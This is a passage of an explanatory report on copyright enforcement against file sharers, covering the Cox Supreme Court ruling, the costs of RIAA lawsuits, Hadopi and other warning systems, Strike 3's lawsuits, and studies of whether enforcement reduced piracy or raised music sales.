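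Cox had neither promoted piracy nor sold a service suited only to piracy. It had known that some of its subscribers infringed, but Thomas held that such knowledge does not make a company liable for "merely providing a service to the general public". The labels objected that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers faced no liability for keeping repeat infringers. He answered that the safe harbour is a defence and does not create liability.

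Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable, because it had not intended to help its subscribers infringe. She objected to the majority recognising only two forms of contributory infringement, and would have left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. In her view, providers could now sell connections to known infringers "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", which upset the bargain Congress made in 1998.

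According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, federal appeals courts had for over 50 years held companies liable when they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The majority seems to have rejected this standard, while Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept a narrower version. Under that version, a rights holder with strong evidence about a particular subscriber might still have had a case against a provider that deliberately helped the subscriber infringe.

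### The other lawsuits

The Cox ruling ended most of the similar cases within weeks. In April, the parties in the largest remaining suits, against Verizon and Optimum (formerly Altice USA), told the judges that they had settled and wanted the cases dismissed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Optimum had already settled a separate $1 billion claim by other labels for an undisclosed sum in 2024, when it still faced the threat of a huge verdict.

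| Provider | Who sued | Amount at stake | What happened after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Labels | $2.6 billion sought | Judge dismissed the case on 24 April 2026 |
| Optimum | Labels | $1.6 billion sought | Both sides asked for dismissal on 22 April 2026 |
| Grande | Labels | $46.8 million verdict in 2022 | Supreme Court set aside the judgment on 6 April 2026 |
| RCN | Film companies | Not reported | Film companies dropped the case permanently |
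| RCN | Labels | Not reported | RCN asked the court to dismiss the case |

A jury found Grande, a Texas provider, liable for infringement of 1,403 recordings. An appeals court upheld that finding but ordered a new trial on damages. After the Supreme Court set the judgment aside, the labels offered to drop the case if each side paid its own costs. Grande refused. It still wanted a formal victory, and it said it had spent about $4 million on a bond to cover the original verdict during its appeal. By late July 2026 the two sides were arguing only about costs, as Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away from Grande piracy* reports.

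RCN, Grande's sister company, says that the labels' suit against it is now the last of its kind. The case began in 2019 and had stalled over access to internal documents. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports RCN's view that the labels never meant to go to trial and filed the suit to gain leverage in their settlement talks with Grande. The labels had not yet responded to this claim.

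### What reason is left to disconnect anyone

Before the ruling, a provider had a financial reason to disconnect a persistent infringer. Suppose a customer pays $70 a month, or $840 a year, and the provider has received notices about ten works the customer shared. A provider held liable would owe at least $7,500 in statutory damages, so giving up a year of the customer's fees was cheaper whenever the chance of liability was above about 11 percent. At the per-work rate the Cox jury chose, a chance of less than one in 1,000 would have been enough. A provider that does not encourage piracy now faces almost no such risk, but it still loses the $840 if it disconnects the customer.

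Commentators disagree about how much of the old system survives. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that the Court left the 1998 protection with no practical effect, since a provider can now avoid liability by doing nothing. Sarnow (2026), in *High Court's Cox Ruling Leaves ISP Copyright Rules Intact*, disagrees. The text of the 1998 law has not changed, and a cautious provider may keep its termination policy in case a court or Congress narrows the ruling. But the policy is now voluntary in practice, and a provider that relaxed it would be hard to sue successfully. Vicarious liability offers rights holders little help, because home internet customers usually pay a flat fee and the Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision on that point.

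Providers can still terminate customers under their own terms of service, and rights holders can still sue subscribers directly, but neither option gives a provider a reason to act against a paying customer based only on a rights holder's accusation.

Congress could restore the incentive by enacting a broader standard of secondary liability or by making the termination policy compulsory. *Copyright Chief Says Cox Ruling Merits Congressional Action* (Moreno, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, who leads the U.S. Copyright Office, told senators in May that the ruling had "left a bit of a hole in the law". By early October, members of both chambers had introduced bills on a different subject. Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* describes them as letting American courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, much as French providers already block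 them at Arcom's request.

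## What enforcement cost and when it pays

The American labels, the French state and the partners in the Copyright Alert System spent very different amounts on each person they accused, and none of the three programmes appears to have earned back its costs. Yet the adult film company Strike 3 Holdings has filed more lawsuits against file sharers every year since 2020, using much the same procedure the labels gave up in 2008.

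### The labels' legal bills

The RIAA's tax returns are public because it is a tax-exempt trade association. BetaNews' *RIAA's return on $58 million in lawyer fees?* added up the 2006 to 2008 returns and found $58.3 million in legal fees and $1.36 million in "anti-piracy restitution", the RIAA's term for money it recovered. A reader who claimed to be a retired accountant posted figures from two earlier returns in the comments on Beckerman's *RIAA tax returns online* (2008).

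| Return | Legal fees | Investigations | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2005 | $15.1 million | $3.2 million | $552,000 |
| Year to March 2006 | $17.3 million | $3.6 million | $614,000 |
| 2006 | $19.4 million | $3.6 million | $456,000 |
| 2007 | $21.2 million | $3.5 million | $516,000 |
| 2008 | $17.6 million | – | $391,000 |

If the five returns cover separate years, as their different figures suggest, the RIAA paid lawyers about $91 million and recovered about $2.5 million. The full bill may have been higher, because the 2008 figure for legal fees covers only three law firms.

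Beckerman, the defence lawyer, took these numbers as proof that the campaign had failed. In a post that Boing Boing's *Financial genius* (2010) quoted with approval, he pointed out that the 2008 recoveries would amount to only 100 settlements at $3,900 each.

Lamy, the RIAA's spokesman, replied in the ABA Journal's *$17M for Legal Fees Is Money Well Spent, RIAA Says* that the fees also paid for copyright notices, advice on pending legislation, long-running litigation over royalties and lawsuits against file-sharing websites. Some recoveries went directly to the labels, including $115 million from a settlement with Kazaa in 2006.

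The Kazaa money came from a company, so it doesn't show whether suing individuals was profitable. But Lamy was right that the RIAA's tax returns leave out most of the settlement money. By early 2005, about 1,700 of the cases against individuals had settled. At $3,000 each, those settlements alone would have raised $5.1 million, twice what the RIAA recorded as recovered in all five returns. The rest probably went to the labels.

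Lamy's point about other work is also plausible. The labels stopped filing new cases in August 2008, but the RIAA still reported paying law firms more than $17 million in its return for that year, including Jenner & Block, which had won the case against Grokster.

A rough estimate of the cost per person is therefore more useful than the 2.3 percent return that BetaNews calculated. In 2006 and 2007 the RIAA spent about $24 million a year on lawyers and investigators, and the labels pursued about 7,000 people a year. If all the money had gone to those cases, the cost would have been about $3,400 per person. The average settlement was $3,500, so at that cost the campaign would have broken even only if nearly everyone paid. The real cost was lower because some of the fees paid for other work, but the income was also lower because some people never paid. The RIAA had described the lawsuits as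 unprofitable, according to MediaPost's *RIAA's Losing Gamble*.

### France: €82 million and €87,000

Critics of Hadopi often compare the €82 million it cost in its first ten years with the €87,000 that courts and prosecutors collected in fines. The French news site Next INpact calculated the first figure, which TorrentFreak (2020) reported. The second comes from Hadopi's report for 2019.

The €82 million can be checked against official figures for eight of the ten years. The culture ministry gave the subsidies for 2010 to 2012 in its answer to a written question from a member of parliament (Le Fur, *Question écrite n° 12762*). Those for 2014 and 2015 come from another member's question (de La Raudière, *Question écrite n° 65836*). Hadopi's *Rapport d'activité 2020* gives the spending for 2017 to 2019.

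| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €10.1 million | Subsidy |
| 2011 | €11.4 million | Subsidy |
| 2012 | €10.3 million | Subsidy |
| 2014 | €6.0 million | Subsidy |
| 2015 | €6.0 million | Subsidy |
| 2017 | €7.8 million | Spending |
| 2018 | €8.0 million | Spending |
| 2019 | €8.4 million | Spending |

These amounts add up to about €68 million. The total would reach €82 million if 2013 and 2016 cost about €7 million each, in line with the surrounding years. The widely reported figure is therefore about right for the public money the agency received.

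The agency's total funding was more than the warnings cost, because the agency did not spend everything it received and also had other tasks, such as promoting legal services and studying how people used culture online. In 2010 it planned to spend €4.6 million of its €10.1 million, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, and at the end of 2019 it still held €5.3 million in working capital. The warning system took between 62 and 67 percent of its spending in 2019 and 2020. If that share was typical of the whole decade, the warnings cost between €50 million and €55 million.

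Internet providers also bore costs, because they had to look up the names and the state did not pay most of them for years. The Ministère de la Culture's *Rapport relatif à l'indemnisation des fournisseurs d'accès à Internet* proposed a fixed rate that would cost the state about €0.6 million a year. It found no simple way to settle what the state owed for 2010 to 2015.

The €87,000 figure is too low because it covers only the fines Hadopi knew about. Prosecutors must tell the agency what happened to each case but often do not. In 2019 Hadopi referred 1,748 cases to prosecutors and learned the outcomes of 759, some of which it had referred in earlier years. The most common outcome, in 343 cases, was a formal reminder of the law with no fine. Prosecutors dropped another 133.

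Hadopi's figures for 2019 are also inconsistent. It counted 122 fines averaging €315, or about €38,000 in total, but it also reported that 2019 accounted for 29 percent of the €87,000, or about €25,000. Suspended fines may explain part of the difference. In September 2019, for example, a court in Gap fined a subscriber €800 and suspended half of it.

Even if the real total were several times larger, fines would have covered a tiny part of the cost. Rights holders received even less. In the 2019 cases that Hadopi knew about, courts awarded them just over €15,000 in damages, which was more than three quarters of all the damages Hadopi had recorded since the system began.

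The number of warnings is a better measure of what the state got for its money. Iptegrity's *Hadopi budget to be slashed as French review 3-strikes* reported that in 2012 the culture minister, Aurélie Filippetti, called €12 million a year and 60 staff an "expensive way to send one million emails". The agency's board had requested €12 million that year, but the ministry paid €10.3 million. In 2019 the agency sent about 832,000 warnings and notices, and the warning system alone cost €6 to €7 for each one.

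### The alert system's budget

The Center for Copyright Information, which ran the American alert system, did not publish its budget, but TorrentFreak (2014) obtained its tax filing for July 2012 to June 2013. The Center spent nearly $3 million that year. Its largest contractor, a communications firm, received more than $680,000. The Center also paid $420,000 for the independent review of the monitoring technology and $670,000 to its director and her consulting firm.

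Another $245,000 went to the arbitration body that handled subscribers' requests for review. The $35 fee could not have covered much of this. Even if all 265 subscribers who asked for a review in the first ten months had paid in full, the fees would have totaled less than $9,300.

TorrentFreak divided the $3 million by the 1.3 million alerts that providers had sent and got roughly $2 per alert, but the two figures cover different periods. The first alerts went out in February 2013, so the filing covers about seven months of preparation and only the first few months of operation, while the 1.3 million alerts were sent over the first ten months. The filing also leaves out what the providers spent on their own technical systems and customer support. An alert therefore probably cost more than $2 during the first year, and the cost could have fallen as the providers sent more.

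The alert system collected no fines or settlements to offset these costs. By about 2011 the RIAA's recoveries had shrunk to $190,000, less than the $250,000 a year it was paying towards the system, according to Flavorwire's *Who's Destroying the Music Industry?*.

### The expected penalty

The labels did not sue mainly to raise money. Lamy told the ABA Journal that their efforts were "primarily designed to foster a respect for the rights of creators". One way to judge whether the suits could deter people is to calculate the expected penalty, which is the chance of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty:

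expected penalty per year = (people penalised per year ÷ people sharing files) × average penalty

The labels pursued about 35,000 people in five years, or 7,000 a year, and the average settlement was $3,500. Nobody knew how many Americans shared files, but EFF wrote in 2007 of "tens of millions". If there were 20 million, each had about a 1 in 2,900 chance of being pursued in a given year, and the expected penalty was $1.23 a year, slightly more than the 99 cents Apple charged for a song.

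| People sharing files | Chance of being pursued in a year | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,429 | $2.45 |
| 20 million | 1 in 2,857 | $1.23 |
| 50 million | 1 in 7,143 | $0.49 |

The calculation assumes that everyone the labels pursued paid, so it slightly overstates the expected penalty from settlements. It also leaves out the two famous jury cases, in which Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum owed $897,000 between them. That is about $26 for each of the 35,000 people pursued, and including it would add about one cent a year to an ordinary file sharer's expected penalty.

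The risk fell mainly on people who offered many songs, because the labels looked for them. If only a tenth of the 20 million file sharers offered enough to attract attention, each of them faced an expected penalty of about $12 a year, and the other 18 million faced almost none.

The labels could not practically have raised the expected penalty enough to matter to most people. To reach $100 a year, about the price of seven albums, they would have had to pursue 571,000 people a year, more than 80 times as many as they did. At $3,400 each, this would have cost almost $2 billion. Or they could have charged each of the 7,000 people they did pursue about $286,000, which almost nobody could have paid.

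In France the figure was lower still. In 2019 Hadopi sent 619,687 first warnings and learned of 122 fines averaging €315, or about six cents per first warning. Even if courts had fined people at the same rate in the cases whose outcome the agency never learned, the figure would have stayed below 20 cents.

Hadopi wanted to make fines more certain, not larger. In October 2019 it asked for the power to offer offenders a settlement itself and, if they refused, to summon them directly to the police court, because the outcome of a referral to a prosecutor depended too much on chance. Its successor, Arcom, still has to go through a prosecutor.

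People may respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ from the real risk measured by the expected penalty. The labels wanted publicity because a parent who reads about a $222,000 verdict may greatly overestimate the danger. Determining whether the publicity reduced copying requires evidence on behaviour.

### Strike 3 Holdings

Strike 3 owns adult film brands such as Vixen and Tushy. It filed its first case in 2017 and had filed more than 20,000 by the end of 2025, including 4,088 that year, according to TorrentFreak. In recent years it has brought more than half of all copyright lawsuits in the United States. Like the labels, it sues John Does and usually settles for a few thousand dollars.

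The company was not the first to see such suits as a source of income. In 2010 the makers of the film *The Hurt Locker* planned to sue tens of thousands of people in one case. Their lawyer, Jeffrey Weaver, said they were "creating a revenue stream", according to TorrentFreak. Judges then stopped plaintiffs from suing hundreds or thousands of people at once, so plaintiffs must now file a separate complaint and pay a separate fee for each defendant. That change and a later ruling that an IP address alone is not enough evidence led almost every other rights holder to stop.

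In *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* (2015), the law professor Matthew Sag found that John Doe suits against groups of defendants had become the most common type of copyright case in several federal court districts. Many were over pornographic films, and in northern Illinois such cases made up more than half of new copyright suits. In a later article, he and Jake Haskell described how these plaintiffs offered to settle for just under the cost of a defence.

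That price is easier to collect when the films are pornographic, because court records are public and a defendant who fights may see their name next to a list of the titles. If winning would cost an innocent subscriber $3,000 in legal fees, and keeping the accusation private is worth another $1,000 to them, they are better off settling for anything below $4,000. A film company suing over an ordinary thriller cannot count on that extra $1,000.

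Strike 3 can also sue over many films at once, because its films are short and people often download several. In one California case, it alleged that a defendant had shared 96 videos. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $72,000. A larger possible award gives defendants a stronger reason to settle.

TorrentFreak listed default judgments of $97,500, $86,250 and $26,250 against defendants who ignored the lawsuit. Each is an exact multiple of the $750 minimum per work, which suggests that the judges awarded the minimum for 130, 115 and 35 works. Some of these defendants may never pay.

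Strike 3's business also depends on low costs. The federal filing fee is $405, so the 2025 cases cost it about $1.7 million in filing fees. Other costs stay low because the complaints are largely alike and few cases go to trial. As an illustration, if each case cost $1,000 in total, including the subpoena and a lawyer's time, and each settlement brought in $3,000, Strike 3 would break even with one defendant in three settling. If half settled, it would earn $500 per case, or about $2 million on the 4,088 cases. If only a quarter settled, it would lose $250 per case.

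Strike 3 does not publish its accounts, so outsiders do not know which of these outcomes is closest to the truth. By the end of 2025 it had closed 2,775 of that year's cases, or 67.9 percent. The court records do not show how many of those ended in a payment, and plaintiffs also drop cases for other reasons. The best evidence that the suits make money is that the company keeps filing more of them.

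In July 2025 the company also sued Meta, alleging that Meta had used BitTorrent to copy 2,396 of its films to train AI models. It sought up to $359 million, the statutory maximum of $150,000 per film. Meta denied the claim and suggested that employees, contractors or visitors had downloaded the films for their own use. Meta is thus relying on the argument that protects individual subscribers, that an internet connection does not identify the person who used it, but it can afford to test that argument in court.

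### Paid warning letters in Germany

In Germany, enforcement against file sharers became a business earlier than in the United States, and it usually relies on warning letters rather than lawsuits against subscribers. A rights holder asks a court to order an internet provider to name the subscribers behind a list of IP addresses. Its law firm then sends each subscriber an *Abmahnung*, a formal warning letter. The letter demands a signed promise not to infringe again, with a penalty for breaking it, and a payment covering damages and the law firm's fee.

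A German warning letter often demands several hundred euros, unlike a first warning from Hadopi. German law lets the sender of a justified warning recover its legal costs from the recipient, so rights holders can send many letters without paying the full cost themselves. Refusing to pay is risky because the loser in a German civil case normally pays both sides' costs. Subscribers who deny sharing the file must explain who else could have used the connection, which removes much of the difficulty that Cobbler Nevada faced in Oregon.

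In 2013 the German parliament tried to make warning letters less profitable. For a first warning to a private person, it set a €1,000 limit on the value used to calculate the lawyer's fee, which reduced the fee to around €150. But the limit does not apply to damages, so the letters could still bring in money.

### Income or less copying

An enforcer that wants income needs each case to bring in more than it costs. The total number of file sharers does not matter, as long as there are enough to sue. Strike 3 could therefore make a profit even if its lawsuits had no effect on anyone who was not sued. Publicity does not help it much, because defendants pay partly to avoid attention.

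An enforcer that wants less copying has to compare its costs with the sales it gains from people it never sues. The labels' break-even point was low. Their trade body spent about $24 million a year, or $1.20 for each of 20 million file sharers. If the lawsuits had led the average file sharer to buy enough music to earn the labels an extra $1.20 a year, they would have paid for themselves without a single settlement. The campaign could therefore have been a good investment even if it lost money on the lawsuits themselves. Copyright and Technology's *The ROI of RIAA Lawsuits* noted at the time that nobody had successfully measured whether any anti-piracy effort worked.

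Sag used a similar distinction to define a copyright troll. He argued that the term should depend on a plaintiff's conduct, not the kind of company it is, and that it fits plaintiffs who sue to profit from litigation rather than to seek compensation or deter infringement. The line is not always clear, since Strike 3 may also want fewer people to copy its films, and the record labels were glad to collect settlements.

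How to read an enforcer's accounts also depends on whether it aims to make money or to stop file sharing. Strike 3's income from lawsuits would end if everyone stopped sharing its films. If every French subscriber had stopped after the first warning, Hadopi would have collected no fines, and its supporters would have called that a complete success.

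## Whether enforcement reduced file sharing

The labels' campaign could have paid for itself if it had led each file sharer to buy slightly more music, but nobody had measured whether it did. Several groups of researchers have since tried to find out what lawsuits, laws and warnings changed. Supporters and critics of enforcement cite their results as proof that it worked or failed, but in doing so they often merge three separate claims:

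- people heard about the lawsuits or the law;
- they shared fewer files;
- they bought more music.

People may know about a law and ignore it. Someone who stops sharing files may still download them, switch to a service that investigators cannot monitor, or just listen to less music, so a drop in sharing does not necessarily mean less copying or more sales. Sales can also rise for reasons unrelated to copying.

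The evidence is strongest for the first claim. In the United States, the share of people who thought trading music files was illegal almost doubled after the RIAA announced its plan to sue. In France, Google searches for "Hadopi" peaked three times between March and May 2009, each time higher than the last, while parliament was debating the law. The other two claims are harder to test, because file sharing and music sales change all the time.

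The better studies compare a country that introduced a law with similar countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose music sales rise by 40 percent after a new law, while sales in neighbouring countries without one rise by 25 percent. Sales are 12 percent higher than expected (1.40 divided by 1.25), and the researchers attribute that gap to the law. This inference is valid only if nothing else that affects sales changed in the first country alone.

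### The American lawsuits

The first figures from the United States suggested that the threat of lawsuits had an immediate effect. The RIAA announced on 25 June 2003 that it would sue individuals. By the week ending 6 July, Kazaa had lost a million users, or 15 percent, according to figures from the audience measurement firm Nielsen//NetRatings reported in *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* (Naraine, 2003). In August, CNN Money reported a survey of 40,000 people in which the number of music files shared fell from 852 million in April to 655 million in June.

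That is a fall of 23 percent. Out-Law's *On-line file-sharers down 23%* reported the same percentage fall in the number of households swapping files, so one of the two outlets may have mislabelled the figure.

The timing makes these numbers hard to interpret. Most of June had passed before the RIAA made its announcement, so the fall since April must have had other causes. One may have been the publicity that spring, when the labels sued four students and began sending warnings by instant message. Another may have been the end of the university year, when many students lost access to fast campus connections. The week ending 6 July also included the Independence Day holiday. All these figures predate the first 261 lawsuits in September.

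The Pew Internet and American Life Project, which regularly surveyed Americans about their internet use, followed file sharing for longer. The criminologist Michael Bachmann analysed its data in *Lesson Spurned* (2007) and found that use of peer-to-peer networks dropped sharply in 2003 and then grew steadily. He concluded that the prosecutions had left most users unimpressed.

After September 2003, people who told an interviewer that they downloaded music were admitting to something for which the labels were suing others. Some of the sharp drop in reported downloading therefore probably came from people hiding it. The later growth may likewise partly reflect people becoming more willing to admit to file sharing. But that would also mean they had become less afraid of a lawsuit, so the growth suggests that the threat was wearing off whether people were sharing more or only admitting more.

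Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, avoided this problem by observing what people did. They selected 2,056 of the 6,000 most active users they found on Kazaa, choosing them so that music genres were equally represented, and tracked the files these users offered during 2003 and 2004. The users did not know they were being studied.

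The users offered fewer files after the legal threats. Those with large collections, who faced most of the risk of a lawsuit, reacted differently from those with smaller ones. But a wide selection of music remained available.

The study has three main limits. It had no comparison group of users whom the labels could not sue, so it could not separate the effect of the threats from other changes on Kazaa. It followed only Kazaa, so it could not distinguish people who stopped sharing from people who moved to another network. And it measured only what people offered, so it could not detect users who emptied their shared folders but kept downloading.

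Music can remain easy to find even when many people stop sharing, because each song needs only one person to offer it. If five people offer a rare song and each independently has a 50 percent chance of stopping, the chance that at least one continues is 97 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of stopping, it is 41 percent. A hit song that 10,000 people offer would almost certainly remain available in either case. Lawsuits against uploaders therefore had to stop nearly all of them before downloaders noticed much difference.

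It is unclear how long the reduction lasted. A working paper on the French law, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2012), reports that a 2008 study by the Bhattacharjee team found that the supply of pirated music eventually returned to its original level. The published version, two years later, cites only the 2006 study and omits this statement, so the claim is weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with the growth that Bachmann found in the Pew data. EFF put peer-to-peer traffic at 45 percent of all internet traffic in 2008, five years after the first suits, though that figure includes lawful uses and large film files.

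### Sweden's law of 2009

Sweden offers a better test because its law took effect on a known date and its neighbours did not change theirs at the same time. On 1 April 2009 Sweden began to apply IPRED, a law named after the European directive behind it. The law lets rights holders request the personal details of people they accuse of infringement. A day later, an operator of exchange points, where internet providers pass traffic to one another, reported a significant drop in Swedish traffic, according to TorrentFreak (2014).

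This report prompted two economists at Uppsala University, Adermon and Liang, to compare Sweden with Norway and Finland. *Piracy and music sales* (2014) found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 percent and increased music sales by 36 percent during its first six months. They concluded that people readily replace pirated music with purchased music.

Adermon and Liang estimated in an earlier version of this research, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), that traffic fell by 18 percent, while sales of physical music rose by 27 percent and digital sales by 48 percent. They found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

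The 16 percent fall was in all Swedish internet traffic, so if the law caused the whole fall by reducing file sharing, file sharing must have fallen by more than 16 percent. It would have fallen by 32 percent if it had made up half of all traffic, or by 20 percent if it had made up 80 percent.

A film contains far more data than a song, so most of the missing traffic was probably video, and the drop in traffic is a poor measure of how much less music people copied. Film sales did not rise, so many people apparently stopped downloading films without buying any. A fall in sharing therefore does not prove a gain in sales.

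The sales estimate has its own weaknesses. The sales data were quarterly, so the first six months provided only two observations for Sweden, and the comparison group had two countries. An unrelated change in the Swedish music market that spring would have affected the result.

Both effects almost disappeared after the first six months. The law made it easier for rights holders to identify file sharers, but it set up no system for sending them warnings or bills. A plausible explanation is that many Swedes stopped sharing files when the risk seemed new and started again when they saw that few people were getting into trouble.

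### French iTunes sales

Supporters of enforcement most often cite *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014). The paper uses the four largest record labels' weekly sales on Apple's iTunes store from July 2008 to May 2011, which the labels provided. It compares France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, the other European countries with the highest iTunes sales.

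The authors treated 30 March 2009 as the start of the law's effect, because the debate in the National Assembly had made it widely known that month. Until then, French sales had followed the same trend as sales in the other five countries. Afterwards they were consistently higher. The authors measured the gap with this equation:

ln(weekly sales) = country's usual level + a × after + b × after × France + error

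The term "after" is 1 for weeks after 30 March 2009 and 0 before, and "France" is 1 for France and 0 elsewhere. Therefore a measures how much sales changed in the comparison countries, and b measures the additional change in France. The estimates for songs were 0.228 for a and 0.203 for b. Because the equation uses logarithms, this value of b means that French song sales were 22.5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been (e^0.203 = 1.225). The gain for albums was 25 percent.

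The paper also reports that song sales rose by 25.5 percent in the comparison countries and by 48 percent in France. The French figure is the sum of 25.5 and the law's estimated effect of 22.5 percent, but the paper's equation compounds the two increases, which gives a French rise of about 54 percent. Dividing 1.48 by 1.255 would therefore understate the law's effect as 18 percent. The paper's error does not change its main result.

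Because only one country had the law, the gap might have arisen by chance. The study therefore repeated the calculation five times, each time treating a different country as if it had passed the law, and found no significant rise in any of them. It estimated that if the law had no effect, there would be about a 3 percent chance of a result as large as the French one.

They then compared sales by genre, which two of the four labels provided. If the law worked by discouraging piracy, sales should have risen most for the most pirated genres. Surveys by the label EMI showed that French users pirated rap and hip hop most, and classical, Christian, folk and jazz least.

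| Genres | Piracy in France | Estimated gain in sales | Chance of a result this large if the law had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, Christian, folk, jazz | Low | 7% | 63% |
| Rock, pop | Average | 17% | 9% |
| Rap, hip hop | High | 30% | 53% |

The gains are in the expected order, which the authors regard as support for their explanation. But the estimates are so imprecise that none is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the authors acknowledge they cannot rule out an equal gain in every genre. The genre results are therefore consistent with less piracy but add little to the evidence for it.

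The study estimated that the law brought the whole music industry a modest €13.8 million a year in extra iTunes revenue. About 70 percent of that, or €9.7 million, went to artists and labels, which is less than the €11.4 million subsidy Hadopi received in 2011. However, the estimate covers only music sold on iTunes, so any gains in films, television or CDs would be additional.

### Objections to the French result

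Critics first questioned the choice of comparison countries. TorrentFreak suggested that Spotify, which was attracting attention in several of them in early 2009, might have held back iTunes sales there. That would have made French sales look high by comparison without any change in France. The paper reports roughly the same result with other comparison groups, but this would not answer the objection if Spotify was also growing in those countries.

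Spotify opened to everyone in France in February 2010, which allows a partial test. If Spotify explained the gap, the gap should have narrowed after that. It may have narrowed towards the end of the data, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, so Spotify remains a possible but unproven explanation.

The newspaper Le Monde proposed another explanation. It found that peaks in French iTunes sales matched peaks in Google searches for "iPhone", which came with the launch of two new models and three Christmas seasons. It argued that new iPhone owners bought music from iTunes, and that many of them were young people who preferred rap to classical music, which would also explain the genre results. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* reported the argument in English.

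Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that Christmas and new iPhones also arrived in the comparison countries, so these events could explain the result only if they had a larger effect in France. To check this, they used data on the number of Apple devices in use. Between 2008 and 2009 the number grew by 194 percent in France and 200 percent in the comparison countries. By 2010 it had grown by 481 percent in France and 586 percent in the comparison countries. Spain had the fastest growth but no unusual rise in iTunes sales. The reply is convincing, although annual figures cannot show what happened in the particular months when French sales pulled ahead.

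The most serious difficulty is timing. French sales began to pull ahead in March 2009, before parliament had passed the law and about 18 months before Hadopi sent its first warning. When the data ended in May 2011, nobody had received a third notice or a penalty. TorrentFreak also pointed to a footnote in an early draft of the paper, which compared the six months before and after the warnings began in September 2010 and found an effect close to zero.

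The authors replied that people may change their behaviour as soon as they hear about a law, particularly if they are unsure whether it is already in force. They cited criminology research which found that announcing a police crackdown can reduce crime before it begins. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the effect, if real, came from publicity about a possible punishment. The study gives no evidence that the warnings themselves increased sales.

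The choice of date also weakens the statistical evidence. In the working paper, the authors explain that they had no strong theory about when the effect should begin and used the sales graph to help choose the date. Choosing a date partly because sales rose then makes a significant result more likely, so the true probability of a chance result is probably higher than 3 percent.

The labels also provided the study's data, and IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version for its internal use. The authors disclosed this in the paper and say that they worked independently and had no preference about the result. The study was peer reviewed and published in an academic journal, which gives some protection against bias, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because the sales figures came from the labels.

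In *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014), Rebecca Giblin, an Australian law professor, looked for the effect in the wider music market. She noted that French recorded music sales fell by 1 percent in 2009, 3.1 percent in 2010, 2.7 percent in 2011 and 2.9 percent in 2012. The average decline was larger in the last two years than in the first two, whereas in Germany, Italy and Spain it became smaller. Giblin argued that the French decline should have slowed if the law had greatly increased sales.

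The wider market figures neither confirm nor contradict the iTunes result. Digital sales were only about 20 percent of the French market in 2011, so a 22.5 percent gain across all of them would have added less than 4 percent to the total. That gain would also have come in 2009, when Danaher and colleagues found that it began, not in 2011 or 2012. The French market did shrink least in 2009.

Danaher and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. They write that any other cause would need to have raised French sales from early 2009, and raised them most in heavily pirated genres. Because the genre differences could be due to chance, another cause would only have to meet the first condition. Publicity around the law remains the best explanation anyone has proposed, but another event in France that spring could have produced the same pattern.

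### Whether the French copied less

Sales figures cannot show directly whether people stopped copying. To address this, Hadopi cited four estimates in a report on its first year and a half. In two of them, the audience of peer-to-peer services fell by 17 and 29 percent, and in the other two, illegal sharing fell by 43 and 66 percent.

Giblin tried to trace these figures. Hadopi attributed the 17 percent to an IFPI report that gives 26 percent. The 29 percent came from a panel of people who had agreed to let a company monitor their internet use, so they were unlikely to behave like ordinary file sharers. A company that sold infringement notices produced the 43 percent, and the French film industry's anti-piracy body produced the 66 percent. None of the four sources had published its methods. The figures may show the direction of the change correctly, but they are not reliable evidence of its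 size.

Hadopi also argued that few people who received a first warning received a second. By July 2013 it had sent about 2 million first warnings and 201,288 second warnings, and had opened 710 files at the third stage. The recording industry presented such figures as proof that 95 percent of people stopped after one warning.

Giblin showed that the numbers would fall at each stage even if nobody changed their behaviour, because the agency acted on only a fraction of the reports it received. She estimated this fraction at roughly 12 percent and assumed that every file sharer had the same 12 percent chance of receiving a warning in any given period. Because about five months passed before a second warning could follow, she counted only the 1,599,847 first warnings sent up to February 2013. A calculation with two other rates shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

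| Assumed chance of another warning | Second warnings expected if nobody changed | Actual number compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 159,985 | 26% more |
| 12% (Giblin's estimate) | 191,982 | 5% more |
| 15% | 239,977 | 16% fewer |

Giblin concluded that the warning figures did not prove a reduction and could even suggest an increase. But her model wrongly gives every user the same chance of a warning. People who share a lot are more likely to be caught both the first and second time, and two convicted subscribers had each been reported at least 100 times. If nobody had changed their behavior, there should therefore have been more second warnings than her model predicts. This makes it more likely that some people did cut back, though the data cannot show how many.

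The small number of third-stage files is even weaker evidence of how users behaved, because Hadopi's limited capacity probably kept the total low. Staff had to investigate each file, and the agency never processed more than 64 in a month, although it could send over 100,000 first warnings in the same time.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behaviour of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 online survey of 2,000 people about the music, films and series they obtained legally and illegally, and what they knew of the Hadopi law. The paper begins with a theoretical model of how a rational user would react to such a law. The first two detections bring only warnings, so a person who has never been caught risks only a warning by starting to share files. The model therefore predicts that the perceived chance of detection should not affect whether someone starts,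 but may lead people who already share files to do so less.

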